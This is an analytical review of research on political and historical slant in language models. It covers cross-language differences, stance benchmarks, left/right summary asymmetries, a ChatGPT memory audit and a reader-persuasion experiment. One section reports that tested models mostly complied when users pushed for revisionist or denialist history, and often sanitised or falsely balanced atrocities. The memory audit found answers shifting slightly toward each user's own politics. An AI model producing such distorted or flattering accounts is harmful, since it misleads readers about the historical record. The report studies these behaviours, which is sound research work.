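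In accounts of battles their own communities had fought, Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles gave their own side more power and initiative than the enemy, while Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles gave it less. Portraying one's own side as weaker can be just as favourable, because it can turn a defeat into a story of resistance. Much of the pattern follows who won. The share of battles that a side won had a correlation of 0.95 with the gap in power, which is unsurprising because winners do more of the defeating. Several differences between languages, including those for Japanese and Arabic, remained after the researchers adjusted for the outcome.

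These studies identify a possible source but don't trace its effect on a model. Guey and colleagues tested whether longer Wikipedia articles in a language explained why models named a claimant more often in that language. Article size explained little of the effect, since adjusting for it reduced the odds ratio for language only from 1.59 to 1.50. But size is a crude measure, because even a short article can credit Popov with inventing the radio. That claim probably appears far more often in Russian-language school materials and news than in any encyclopedia. Language-specific text also cannot explain every difference between models, because post-training can move a model towards its developer's country.

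### Translation

A difference between languages could still come from how the questions were translated. The risk is low for "Who invented the radio?" and higher for the Romanian statements. One of them calls Ceauşescu's contributions "irrefutable", and a slightly weaker Russian word could change how many models agree. "Predominantly" can mean more than half or nearly all, so its translations could also differ in strength.

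The labelling can introduce error because a judge might recognise Popov's name more easily in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Guey and colleagues checked for this by looking only at claimants whose associated language uses the Latin alphabet, and the language effect persisted, with an odds ratio of 1.49.

*Clash of Languages* gives a rough estimate of how much word choice matters. Its neutral prompts used five interchangeable phrases, such as "about" and "regarding". Positions shifted by 0.163 on the study's scale when the phrase changed, by 0.284 when the language changed, and by 0.085 when the model changed. Language had a larger effect than phrasing, but not by enough to ignore translation, since a poor translation can change more than a synonym does. The study used only one translation of each phrase for every model, so a mistranslation would push all the models in the same direction.

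Two independent translations of every question would give a better estimate of the effect of language. If the answers to two Russian versions differ from each other as much as they differ from the answer to the English version, language itself explains little of the difference. Another useful experiment would vary the language of the question but require every answer in English. In the study of inventions, 99.2 percent of answers were in the language of the question, so the study could not separate the effect of the question's language on what the model recalled from the effect of the answer's language on what it wrote.

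### When a national version is the better one

People who ask in different languages may also want different things. Someone asking about early aviation in Portuguese is more likely to be Brazilian, and an answer that includes Santos-Dumont is probably more useful to them. A historian writing for Brazilian readers would include him too.

Readers of a national history usually know whose perspective it presents, but a chatbot doesn't indicate whose perspective its account reflects. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Christoph Steinert warns that language models in search engines could reinforce "information bubbles along linguistic divides", and the university notes that most users would find such biases hard to detect. Users who read only one language have the most to gain from an account in another language, but they cannot easily check one. None of these studies measured what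 readers came to believe, so the risk is plausible but untested.

A model also should not always compromise between national versions. The Hungarian census of 1910 recorded Romanian as the mother tongue of a little over half of Transylvania's population. This figure supports the consensus answer better than the Hungarian outlier if "predominantly" means more than half, but it favors the outlier if the word means an overwhelming majority. A good default account would give the figure and the territory it covers in both languages.

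Creanga and colleagues found that the Russian article on Bessarabia for two decades barely mentioned Soviet deportations, while the Romanian one gave them much more space. The deportations happened, so the Romanian article was more complete on this point, even though its overall tone was more nationalistic in some years. A model trained to give the same account in every language could do so by leaving the deportations out of every version.

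## What an instruction adds to the default text

Comparing a model's default account with what it writes when asked for a viewpoint helps show how strong its latent bias is. A user who notices a slant in the default can easily correct it if a few words of instruction reverse it. But if some of the slant remains, a user who asks for the other side's account will get a weaker version of that account.

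### The same request with and without a viewpoint

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a very large scale. The team started with 1.77 million real chatbot prompts. They extracted 212 issues from the prompts about politics and made 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from those asking for help with a text, keeping the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has three versions. "Capitalism" gives no viewpoint, "capitalism being good" asks for a favourable text, and "capitalism being bad" asks for an unfavourable one. Combining each template with each version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts, of which the team used 636,000.

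The researchers tested eight models in November 2024 and added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3 in July 2025. The two later models behaved much like the others, but all ten are now well behind the best chatbots. One of the ten, the larger Llama 3.1, also served as the judge, rating every text on a five-point scale: only in favour, mostly in favour with a brief mention of the other side, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, and only against. Its ratings often differed from human labels on "only" versus "mostly", but almost never on "for" versus "against".

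Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a majority stance on an issue if at least half of its texts about the issue fall into the same category. When the prompt gave no viewpoint, every model had a majority stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. "Neutral" counts as a stance, so the models took sides on fewer issues, between 43 and 52 percent depending on the model. Nearly everyone would want some of those stances, since 25 of the 212 issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy.

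The counts for GPT-4o-mini show what the instruction changed. Each number is the number of issues on which most texts fell into that category.

| Prompt | Only in favour | Mostly in favour | Neutral | Mostly against | Only against | Refused | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No viewpoint | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 32 |
| "... being good" | 90 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 33 |
| "... being bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 111 | 0 | 15 |

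The instruction usually worked. When told to write a favourable text, GPT-4o-mini gave mostly favourable ones on 167 issues, or 79 percent. The remaining 21 percent overstates how often the instruction failed, because most texts were neutral, unfavourable or refused on only 12 issues. The other 33 issues had no majority in any category, and many were probably split between "only in favour" and "mostly in favour".

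Asking for a viewpoint also made GPT-4o-mini's texts more one-sided. With a viewpoint in the prompt, the number of issues with wholly favourable texts rose from 12 to 90, and the number with wholly unfavourable ones from 24 to 111. By default, the model took a side on 111 issues, but on 75 of them it usually mentioned the other side too. Those mentions may make the lean harder to spot, as Entman warned about news reports that include opposing facts but let one interpretation dominate.

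The more often a model wrote wholly favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote wholly unfavourable ones on request, with a correlation of −0.58 across the issues. Both tendencies may come from a shortage of opposing arguments in the training data, rather than the first causing the second. For example, few people argue against helping the homeless, one of the issues GPT-4o-mini wrote about most favourably, so a model has few such arguments to imitate.

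This resistance probably affects some users more than others. For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the default texts with the views of Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith.com, a website where visitors answer policy questions. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average 0.27 away from the Democrats and 0.77 away from the Republicans. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, and 20 issues are few. But if the pattern holds more widely, users who want a conservative text will more often be asking a model to write against its default.

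Fifteen of the 212 issues are historical, including the Yugoslav Wars and the Chinese Communist Revolution. The stance scale suits these less well than it suits policies, because a stance on an event is a poor measure of slant in an account of it. Almost any text about the Yugoslav Wars will be against them, and two texts that are equally against them can blame different governments.

### Asking for the left and asking for the right

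*IssueBench* tests whether a model can argue for or against an issue. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests left and right directly, with a task closer to historical summary. Nine models summarised 1,000 news articles, split evenly between left, centre and right by AllSides label. Each model summarised every article four times in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), once faithfully and once each from the left, the centre and the right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right without seeing the instruction.

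The table gives the share of summaries that received the label the prompt asked for. The last column shows the odds of success for left-slanted requests divided by the odds for right-slanted ones. For GPT-5, the odds are 0.888 / 0.112, or 7.9, for the left and 0.605 / 0.395, or 1.5, for the right, which gives a ratio of 5.2.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Left odds ÷ right odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
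| Grok 4 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.834 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.888 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.974 | 0.613 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.644 | 0.952 | 0.527 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.519 | 0.952 | 0.324 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.118 | 0.894 | 0.068 | 1.8 |

Left-slanted requests succeeded more often for every model in the table. When a request failed, Gemini nearly always labelled the summary as centre rather than as the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse. They suggest that safety training makes models cautious and treat this as established in their conclusion, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

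Gemini, the judge, could have produced some of the collapse. When it labelled human-written articles, its agreement with AllSides was only 0.205, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it chose "centre" too often. A judge with that bias will miss mild slant in both directions and will give high scores to centrist requests, as Gemini did here.

The judge could cause the asymmetry only if it needed stronger evidence to call a text right-wing than to call it left-wing. A general tendency to rate texts as centrist would not alone favour the left. This is possible, for example because the judge may have learned to treat the vocabulary of business pages as neutral. But if the judge were the whole explanation, and it treated every model's writing alike, the odds ratios should be about the same. They range from 1.6 to 5.2, so the models that wrote the summaries probably contribute too.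 Gemini's own summaries have the lowest ratio, which could mean that it writes the two sides more evenly or that, as the judge, it is better at recognising right-wing text in its own style.

The asymmetry could also come from the models' default text. Suppose a model's default summary is slightly to the left of what the judge rates as the centre. If the left and right instructions move the text equally far, the left-slanted version will be clearly on the left, while the right-slanted one may only reach the centre. The judge's ratings would then be correct, the model would have followed both instructions equally, and the gap would reflect latent bias in the default text.

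A much larger study found an asymmetry in the opposite direction, which makes this explanation more plausible. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open models answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test while playing each of 200,000 invented people. The test gives two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every person's description and repeated the test.

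In most comparisons, the right-authoritarian label had the larger effect. It moved Llama-3.1-70B 4.67 points to the right on the economic scale and 7.18 points towards authority on the social scale. The left-libertarian label moved it 1.02 points to the left and 1.90 points towards liberty. Without either label, the models' answers were already mostly left-libertarian, so they had further to move towards the right-authoritarian position. This is consistent with the results for news summaries if a request for right-wing text produces a bigger change but more often fails to reach the requested position. Kennedy and colleagues measured only whether the text reached that position, while Bernardelle and colleagues measured how far the answers moved.

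The two studies differ in too many other ways to resolve the question. Ticking "agree" is easier than writing a convincing conservative summary, and the labels are crude. Three of the four smaller models moved to the right on economics when the researchers labelled their characters left-libertarian. Americans often use "libertarian" for supporters of free markets, which might explain the shift.

A better test would have people from the left and the right rate the summaries, along with several model judges, and would measure each model's default on the same scale. If models write liberal history more forcefully than conservative history, then in an experiment that gives readers one of each, any difference in effect may come from how forcefully the texts are written, not their ideology.

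### Asking for a false version of the past

A conservative account of Seattle can be accurate, but some requests ask a model to contradict the historical record. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, it gives a factual version based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist version that a government or movement has promoted. For the Holocaust, for example, the factual version describes the murder of about six million Jews as state policy, and the revisionist version is the deniers' claim that the genocide was exaggerated or made up.

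Each event became eleven writing tasks: a plain question, a textbook chapter, a structured data record, a correction to a newspaper article, a new newspaper article, a social media post, a commemorative speech, arguments for a debate, a museum label, a policy brief and a fact check. Each task had a neutral prompt and one that pushed for the revisionist version. Three model judges compared each answer with the factual and revisionist versions of the event, and an answer counted as non-factual if at least two judges classified it as not matching the factual version.

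| Model | Non-factual, neutral prompt | Non-factual, revisionist prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The judges then graded the non-factual answers from 1 to 4:

- **1, fully revisionist:** the answer presents the false version as true.
- **2, sanitised:** it mentions the event but leaves out or softens the worst facts. Calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" is an example.
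- **3, falsely balanced:** it treats both versions as equally valid.
- **4, mostly factual:** it admits the main facts but hedges or makes small mistakes.

With neutral prompts, full revisionism was rare. It made up 0.8 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers and 4.2 percent of Mistral's, or about one in a thousand and one in 75 of all their answers, respectively. Sanitised answers were much more common and accounted for over half of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers. Grok-3-mini leaned more towards false balance, which made up 44.7 percent of its non-factual answers. A quarter of Qwen's non-factual answers were "mostly factual", so the overall rates of non-factual answers include many minor faults.

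Some false balance comes from the tasks themselves. The debate task asks for one paragraph supporting a disputed claim and one opposing it, so a model that follows the instruction will give the false version its own paragraph. Ortu and colleagues accept that debate answers are harder to judge.

The neutral prompts may also have been unusually helpful. Google's Gemma 3 was given the factual version and told to reflect mainstream consensus when it wrote them, so some of the facts could have ended up in the prompts. Someone who types a bare question about an obscure massacre might get a worse answer.

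Gemma was instructed to write the revisionist prompts as a person with strong ideological convictions, using approaches such as "Debunk commonly accepted claims". These prompts combine a viewpoint with a demand for particular falsehoods, and often with an attempt to persuade. The jump to between 81 and 97 percent therefore shows that these models rarely resisted a user who wanted a false account, but not how far an account would stray from the facts if the user asked only for a viewpoint, such as a Japanese conservative's view of the Second World War.

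Compliance is not always a fault. A teacher might want a sample of Soviet propaganda for a class to analyze, and a model that supplied a good one would count as non-factual. The danger is greater when the text reaches readers who don't know what the prompt said.

All five models are small or medium-sized, and stronger ones may resist biased prompts more. Richter's *Od promptu k biasu* also studied such prompts on historical subjects and found that less advanced models, such as GPT-4o mini, tended to adopt the prompt's bias, while more capable ones could correct it and explain the problem to the user.

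The benchmark measures distortion of history rather than left-right slant. The revisionist versions come from Stalin's government, the Chinese state, Japanese nationalists and neo-Nazis, among others. A model that softened only the crimes of communist governments could get the same score as one that softened only those of fascist governments. The rates by country don't show a slant either. They were 11.4 percent for Germany, 12.2 percent for Russia and the Soviet Union, and 38.4 percent for Guinea, which suggests that the models did worse where they had less to learn from. Only two of the 500 events come from the United States.

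The score also counts mistakes that have no obvious political slant. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a museum label about the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. The model invented a burst dam instead. An account can also be slanted and still count as factual. Both of the Seattle accounts composed earlier would probably pass, since neither denies anything important.

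Five people checked 30 of the answers, and the model judges' majority matched theirs 86 percent of the time. That is a small sample, but the gap between neutral and revisionist prompts is far too large for errors at that rate to explain.

### Formats and roles

Many prompts affect an account without stating a viewpoint. Ortu and colleagues found that the neutral versions of some tasks produced many more non-factual answers than those of others. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the highest rates, and fact checks, data records and textbook chapters had the lowest. A 280-character post has little room for the worst facts, and a memorial speech has a purpose besides informing people. A user who asks for a short label about a strike therefore makes a sanitised account more likely without meaning to.

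A prompt can also assign the model a role. The liberal framing that Shu and colleagues found did not depend on their "historian and teacher" role, but another role or model could give a different result.

*AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge* (Werner, 2026) compares answers to five questions from a Polish school textbook, including whether Alexander of Macedon deserves to be called "Great" and what Stalin's planned economy led to. ChatGPT answered them in Polish in February 2026, both in its ordinary form and in the role of an analytical researcher. Google's NotebookLM and an AI agent worked from the textbook itself.

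The researcher role changed the kind of text more than its politics. In that role, ChatGPT's five answers totaled 3,323 words, up from 1,959 for ordinary ChatGPT, and the average sentence grew from 12 words to 17. On Brexit, ordinary ChatGPT listed each side's arguments. As a researcher, it also sorted them into claims about values and claims about facts, and pointed out that the slogan of "control" was vague.

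The framing also differed slightly. On Stalin, ordinary ChatGPT set "rapid industrialization" against "enormous suffering", while the researcher version called the result "modernization paid for with administrative violence". The second phrase makes it clearer who caused the suffering, but it is hard to say whether that makes it further left or right.

The most heated language came from NotebookLM, which had no assigned role. Its answer on Brexit included the idea that leaving the EU was the only way to rebuild the "national soul". It may have been describing what Brexit supporters believed, and its source was a textbook, so the language can't be clearly attributed to the model or a prompt. Despite working from a textbook, NotebookLM also wrongly dated Stalin's turn to central planning to 1792.

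Werner calls the work a pilot study. It did not measure left-right slant, and its five questions are too few to separate the effect of a role from ordinary variation between answers.

The 200,000 characters that Bernardelle and colleagues used better show how much a role can change a model's answers without a political label. They included a historian from Ankara who specialises in Turkish journalism and an athletics coach from Sri Lanka. Most answers stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test, but some moved a long way. Across all the characters, Llama-3.1-70B's answers covered 49 percent of the test's space, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's covered 14 percent. A few unusual characters can add a lot to those percentages. Still, a character's job or interests seem to affect a larger model's political answers more, and telling a chatbot to answer "as a union organiser" or "as a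 shipyard owner" supplies a viewpoint without naming one.

### What a chatbot remembers about the user

A user can also supply that information without putting it in the prompt. ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Most studies of bias miss this because they use the developer's API, which gives the model no information about who is asking.

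Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested the effect in people's own accounts just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT each of a set of political questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without information about which answers had used memory.

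Asking twice with memory off shows how much difference to expect by chance. The gap in slant between memory-on and memory-off answers exceeded this chance difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

With memory on, Democrats also got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. That is a very small change, about the same as one answer in twelve moving by a single point. The change may have been larger for a few people, such as those who had often discussed politics with ChatGPT.

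The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and thinks the slant came from what the answers emphasised. An earlier version of the post, quoted by Tameez (2026) in Nieman Lab, said that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Users are unlikely to notice differences that small.

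These results are preliminary, and CITP warns that the numbers may change. The evidence that memory shifts answers towards the user's side (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that it changes their slant at all (p < 0.001). However, the comparison may understate personalisation as a whole, because the memory-off answers were not completely anonymous. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location.

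Slant from memory falls between latent bias and prompted framing. It depends on what the user has told the chatbot as well as on training, but the user did not ask for it in the question and may have forgotten the conversation it came from. A latent lean to the left, of the kind API tests find, gives everyone a similar slant, while memory gives people on opposite sides slightly different accounts, each closer to what they already think.

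CITP asked about candidates, tariffs and local election news, so its results may not carry over to history. A user's politics are less relevant to a question about the Seattle strike than to one about whom to vote for. But a user who has spent weeks asking ChatGPT for help with a union campaign might well get more about the kitchens and less about the mayor. The audit would be straightforward to repeat with historical questions, and the answers would be easier to compare with a fixed reference than answers about an ongoing election.

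## The experiment that compared default and prompted accounts with Wikipedia

Most of the evidence so far concerns what models write rather than how it affects readers. In a US study, Shu and colleagues tested whether slanted accounts of history change readers' opinions. Participants read a default account of two historical events, a version written from a liberal or conservative viewpoint, or an edited Wikipedia article, and then gave their opinions on related issues.

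*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same four researchers, describes the materials in more detail and reports how much participants remembered.

### Two events in four versions

The two events were the Seattle General Strike and the campaign of the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that formed around San Francisco in 1968. Most of the groups were for students from a particular ethnic minority. The coalition wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour, and its campaign led many universities to create Ethnic Studies departments.

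Karell and colleagues wanted events that a model could summarise well but most participants would know little about. They also wanted one movement that had succeeded and one that had failed. They ran the study in spring 2024, when Americans were arguing about student activism and diversity programmes, so many participants would already have had opinions about the issues even if they knew little about the events.

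The researchers prepared four versions of each event, all of similar length:

- **Wikipedia:** the current article, which they lightly edited for length while trying to keep all the core information.
- **Default:** a summary by GPT-4o in the role of a historian and teacher, with no viewpoint specified.
- **Liberal:** a summary by GPT-4o after a system message containing political questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, with liberal answers.
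- **Conservative:** the same, but with conservative answers.

The survey answers gave the model a viewpoint without instructing it to persuade anyone, so the liberal and conservative versions are examples of prompted framing, not persuasive prompting. The answers covered politics in general and were the same for both events, so GPT-4o had to infer what a person with those opinions would emphasise about a strike in 1919.

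Entries in LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models write from memory, give an idea of how a default account of these events can sound, though they come from other models and were not part of the experiment. The entry *Seattle General Strike*, written by Meta's Llama 3.3, calls the strike "a landmark labor action". A Yale press release about the experiment calls it "a five-day general work stoppage". Both descriptions are defensible, but "landmark" suggests an achievement. The Llama entry also contains an error of fact rather than framing, since it lists the Industrial Workers of the World among the unions of its rival, the American Federation of Labor.

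DeepSeek's LLMpedia entry on the student strikes is a clearer case. It describes education at the time as "dominated by Eurocentric curricula that marginalized" the histories of African Americans and other minorities. The students said much the same, and they may have been right, but the entry presents their complaint, which was the main argument for Ethnic Studies, as background fact.

### What the participants did

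Karell and colleagues recruited 2,410 adults through Forthright, an online survey platform. Of these, 402 left before finishing, at similar rates across the four conditions. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either text. The final sample of 1,912 people resembled the US population in age, gender, race, education, income and political ideology.

Removing the 115 fast readers from the 2,008 people who finished would leave 1,893, but the introduction to *Generating the Past* gives 1,907, a discrepancy of about 1 percent of the sample. A more important concern is that the 30-second rule could remove different kinds of people from different conditions, because people can read an easy text faster. Karell and colleagues repeated their analysis of recall with all 2,008 people and found consistent results. The main article on opinions does not mention a similar check.

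Participants first answered questions about themselves, including their political ideology. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the four versions. Participants read their assigned version of the student protests account and answered questions, then did the same for the Seattle strike. The opinion questions covered issues such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

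### The average effect

Readers of the default account gave more liberal answers than readers of Wikipedia. The liberal version had about twice as large an effect, and the conservative version moved answers in the conservative direction.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d | Chance that a random reader is more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
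| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| Default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | 46% |

All three differences were statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. A difference of 0.21 and a d of 0.28 imply a spread of about 0.75 points, so people who read the same text differed far more than the group averages did.

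The percentages in the last column follow from d if the scores in each group form a bell curve with the same spread. Suppose we pick one default reader and one Wikipedia reader at random and subtract the second score from the first. On average, the result is 0.14 standard deviations. The spread of that result is √2 standard deviations, because both scores vary. The chance that it is above zero is therefore:

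Φ(0.14 / √2) = Φ(0.099) ≈ 0.54

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the texts had no effect, the chance would be 50 percent. A shift of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved a full point, say from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal", and the other nine did not move.

The estimate is also imprecise. With about 478 people in each condition, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.13, so the true effect of the default account could be anywhere from almost zero to about the effect measured for the liberal version.

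Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. On their scale, 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal, so the shift from 3.47 to 3.57 just crosses the halfway point. A shift of the same size from 3.2 to 3.3 would have stayed on the moderate side. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, is more cautious in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, where he calls the effects "modest". He had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect.

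Karell also told Dolan that the effect probably appeared because the events were unfamiliar. He would have expected no effect for the attacks of September 11, 2001, since many people already have firm views about them. This limits the result, but perhaps not by much in practice, because people often ask chatbots about events they know little about.

Shu and colleagues conclude that latent bias can influence opinions about as much as prompted framing does. Compared with Wikipedia, GPT-4o's default account shifted opinions about as much as the conservative version did, and about half as much as the liberal one. These comparisons don't directly show how much the instructions added. Compared with the default account, which had a score of 3.57, the liberal instruction moved opinions by 0.10 (to 3.67), and the conservative instruction moved them by 0.21 in the other direction (to 3.36). The conservative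 instruction therefore shifted opinions about twice as much as the liberal one, although the default account already led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did.

### Effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives

Shu and colleagues then estimated the effects separately for people who had described themselves as liberal, moderate or conservative.

| Version, compared with Wikipedia | Liberal readers | Moderate readers | Conservative readers |
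|---|---|---|---|
| Default | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Liberal | +0.205 | +0.177 | +0.190 |
| Conservative | not significant | not significant | −0.173 |

The first row seems to contradict the main result. The overall effect is roughly the average of the three groups' effects, so if the default account really shifted opinions by 0.10 overall, it must have shifted them in at least one group.

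Smaller groups probably explain most of this. If each ideology makes up a third of the sample, each comparison would have about 160 default readers and 160 Wikipedia readers instead of 478 of each, and the margin of error would grow from about ±0.095 to ±0.165 points. A true shift of 0.10 points within a group would then be significant only about one time in five. Even if the default account shifted all three groups by that amount, there would be nearly an even chance that none of the three results was significant. The liberal version's effects were large enough to be significant even in these smaller groups.

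Shu and colleagues also used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". It gave moderate support for no effect in each of the non-significant cases, which usually means that the data are three to ten times more likely under that hypothesis than under the other. This ratio depends on how large an effect the analysis assumes is likely. With one widely used setting (a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.707), even a measured shift of 0.10 in groups of 160 would favour "no effect" by about four to one, because that setting gives a lot of weight to large effects, which the data rule out. Moderate support for no effect is therefore compatible with the default account having had a small effect within a group.

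The groups may also have differed by chance. If slightly more liberals happened to read the default account than the Wikipedia article, part of the difference in average opinion would reflect their existing views rather than the text. Comparing people of the same ideology removes most of that error. Shu and colleagues could check this using the full sample by estimating one overall effect of the default account, adjusted for ideology. Until then, the default result is best treated as a small average effect that has not been shown within any particular ideological group.

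### Why the conservative version moved fewer people

The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues mention research on motivated reasoning, which suggests that people accept information that fits their beliefs and resist information that does not. That would explain why liberals resisted the conservative version, but not why conservatives moved 0.19 points towards the liberal one, almost as much as liberals did.

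Shu and colleagues also suggest that the conservative prompt worked against the model's latent bias and so produced a less persuasive text. This would fit the weaker right-slanted news summaries that Kennedy and colleagues found. The choice of events could have had the same effect. It is harder to write a persuasive conservative account of a student movement that won its main demand, or of a peaceful strike over pay, because the facts favour the other side. A violent strike might have provided better material for the conservative version.

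The asymmetry may also be smaller than it appears in the table. A significant result for conservatives and a non-significant one for moderates do not show that the two groups reacted differently, because the moderate result may have only just missed the threshold. The overall shift was −0.11, so if the three groups were the same size and conservatives moved by −0.173, liberals and moderates must have moved by about −0.08 on average. The Bayesian analysis strongly supported no effect on liberals, so most of that movement would have to come from moderates, at around −0.15. The real group sizes would change this estimate somewhat, but the best-supported difference is between liberals, who hardly moved, and the other two groups.

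### Were the AI texts just easier to read?

*Generating the Past* reports two studies of recall. The second used the same four versions of the same two events as the opinion experiment, and has the same final number of participants and ethics approval number. The two papers almost certainly report recall and opinion results from the same experiment. They are therefore not two independent tests of how people react to AI-written history, and anything unusual about these texts would affect both sets of results.

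After each text, participants answered three multiple-choice questions about facts that appeared in all four versions. Readers of the default account scored higher than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48), which implies that a random default reader would outscore a random Wikipedia reader about 63 percent of the time. The d was also 0.48 in the first study, of 193 people, which compared a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. In that study, however, the researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers and told it to include the information. The second study was a fairer test because the researchers wrote the questions after the texts.

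Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI summaries were simply clearer. The summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia texts and scored better on two standard readability formulas. With so few texts, though, the researchers could not tell which feature helped people remember.

Clearer writing could also explain the opinion result without any difference in slant. Even if the default account and the Wikipedia article were equally sympathetic to the shipyard workers, readers who took in more of the story would probably feel more of that sympathy, so the easier text would produce more liberal opinions. This is a serious possibility because the recall gap is more than three times as large as the opinion gap.

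The conservative version provides some evidence against the idea that ease of reading makes people more liberal regardless of what they read. GPT-4o wrote that version too, and its readers remembered slightly more than readers of the default or liberal versions, yet their opinions moved to the right. Ease of reading could still explain the default account's effect, because clear writing could strengthen whatever message a text already has, which would be conservative in the conservative version and mildly liberal in the default one.

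Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give its default summaries a liberal framing for a wide range of similar events, which is some direct evidence that the default texts were slanted. Framing therefore probably contributed to the effect on readers, but the experiment cannot show how much of the 0.10 came from framing and how much from clarity. The researchers could test this by adding a fifth version, the Wikipedia article rewritten in shorter sentences with the same facts, order and labels. If that version moved opinions as far as the default account did, clarity would be enough to explain the result.

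The researchers could use the recall scores they already have to compare default and Wikipedia readers who remembered the same number of facts and see whether the opinion gap remained. This would be weaker evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how much people remembered. For example, a Wikipedia reader with a perfect score may have been more interested in history than a default reader with the same score.

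Other research suggests that the recall advantage depends on how people learn. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which people who used model summaries learned less deeply than people who searched the web, and then wrote sparser and less original advice. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports that there were seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. These results can fit with those of Karell and colleagues, who gave everyone a finished text and tested their memory of it immediately. Someone who has to find and compare several pages may learn more than someone who reads either an AI summary or a single Wikipedia article.

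### Does the effect come from latent bias?

Yale University's press release, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), states that latent biases from training caused the effect. Even if framing explains the whole effect, that conclusion holds only if the two default texts are typical of what GPT-4o writes and if it writes that way because of how OpenAI trained it.

The experiment had 1,912 readers but only one default text for each event. Its statistical tests account for chance differences between readers but not between texts, so they cannot show whether other default texts would have the same effect. Another default account of the Seattle strike, for example, might have given more space to Mayor Hanson and had no effect on opinions.

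The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which means it nearly always picked the most likely next word. This makes the text easier to reproduce but not necessarily typical. Ordinary chatbots use some randomness, so their users get a range of accounts, and picking the most likely word at each step may not produce an account in the middle of that range. The researchers could have allowed for this variation by using fifty default accounts of each event and assigning a few participants to each account, which would have cost little more. Karell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few texts.

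The two events are not independent tests, because every participant read about the student protests first. Shu and colleagues found similar results when they analysed each event on its own, but a participant's opinions about strikes could reflect both the default account of the Seattle strike and the default account of the protests they had read a few minutes earlier. Reversing the order for half the participants would have separated the two effects.

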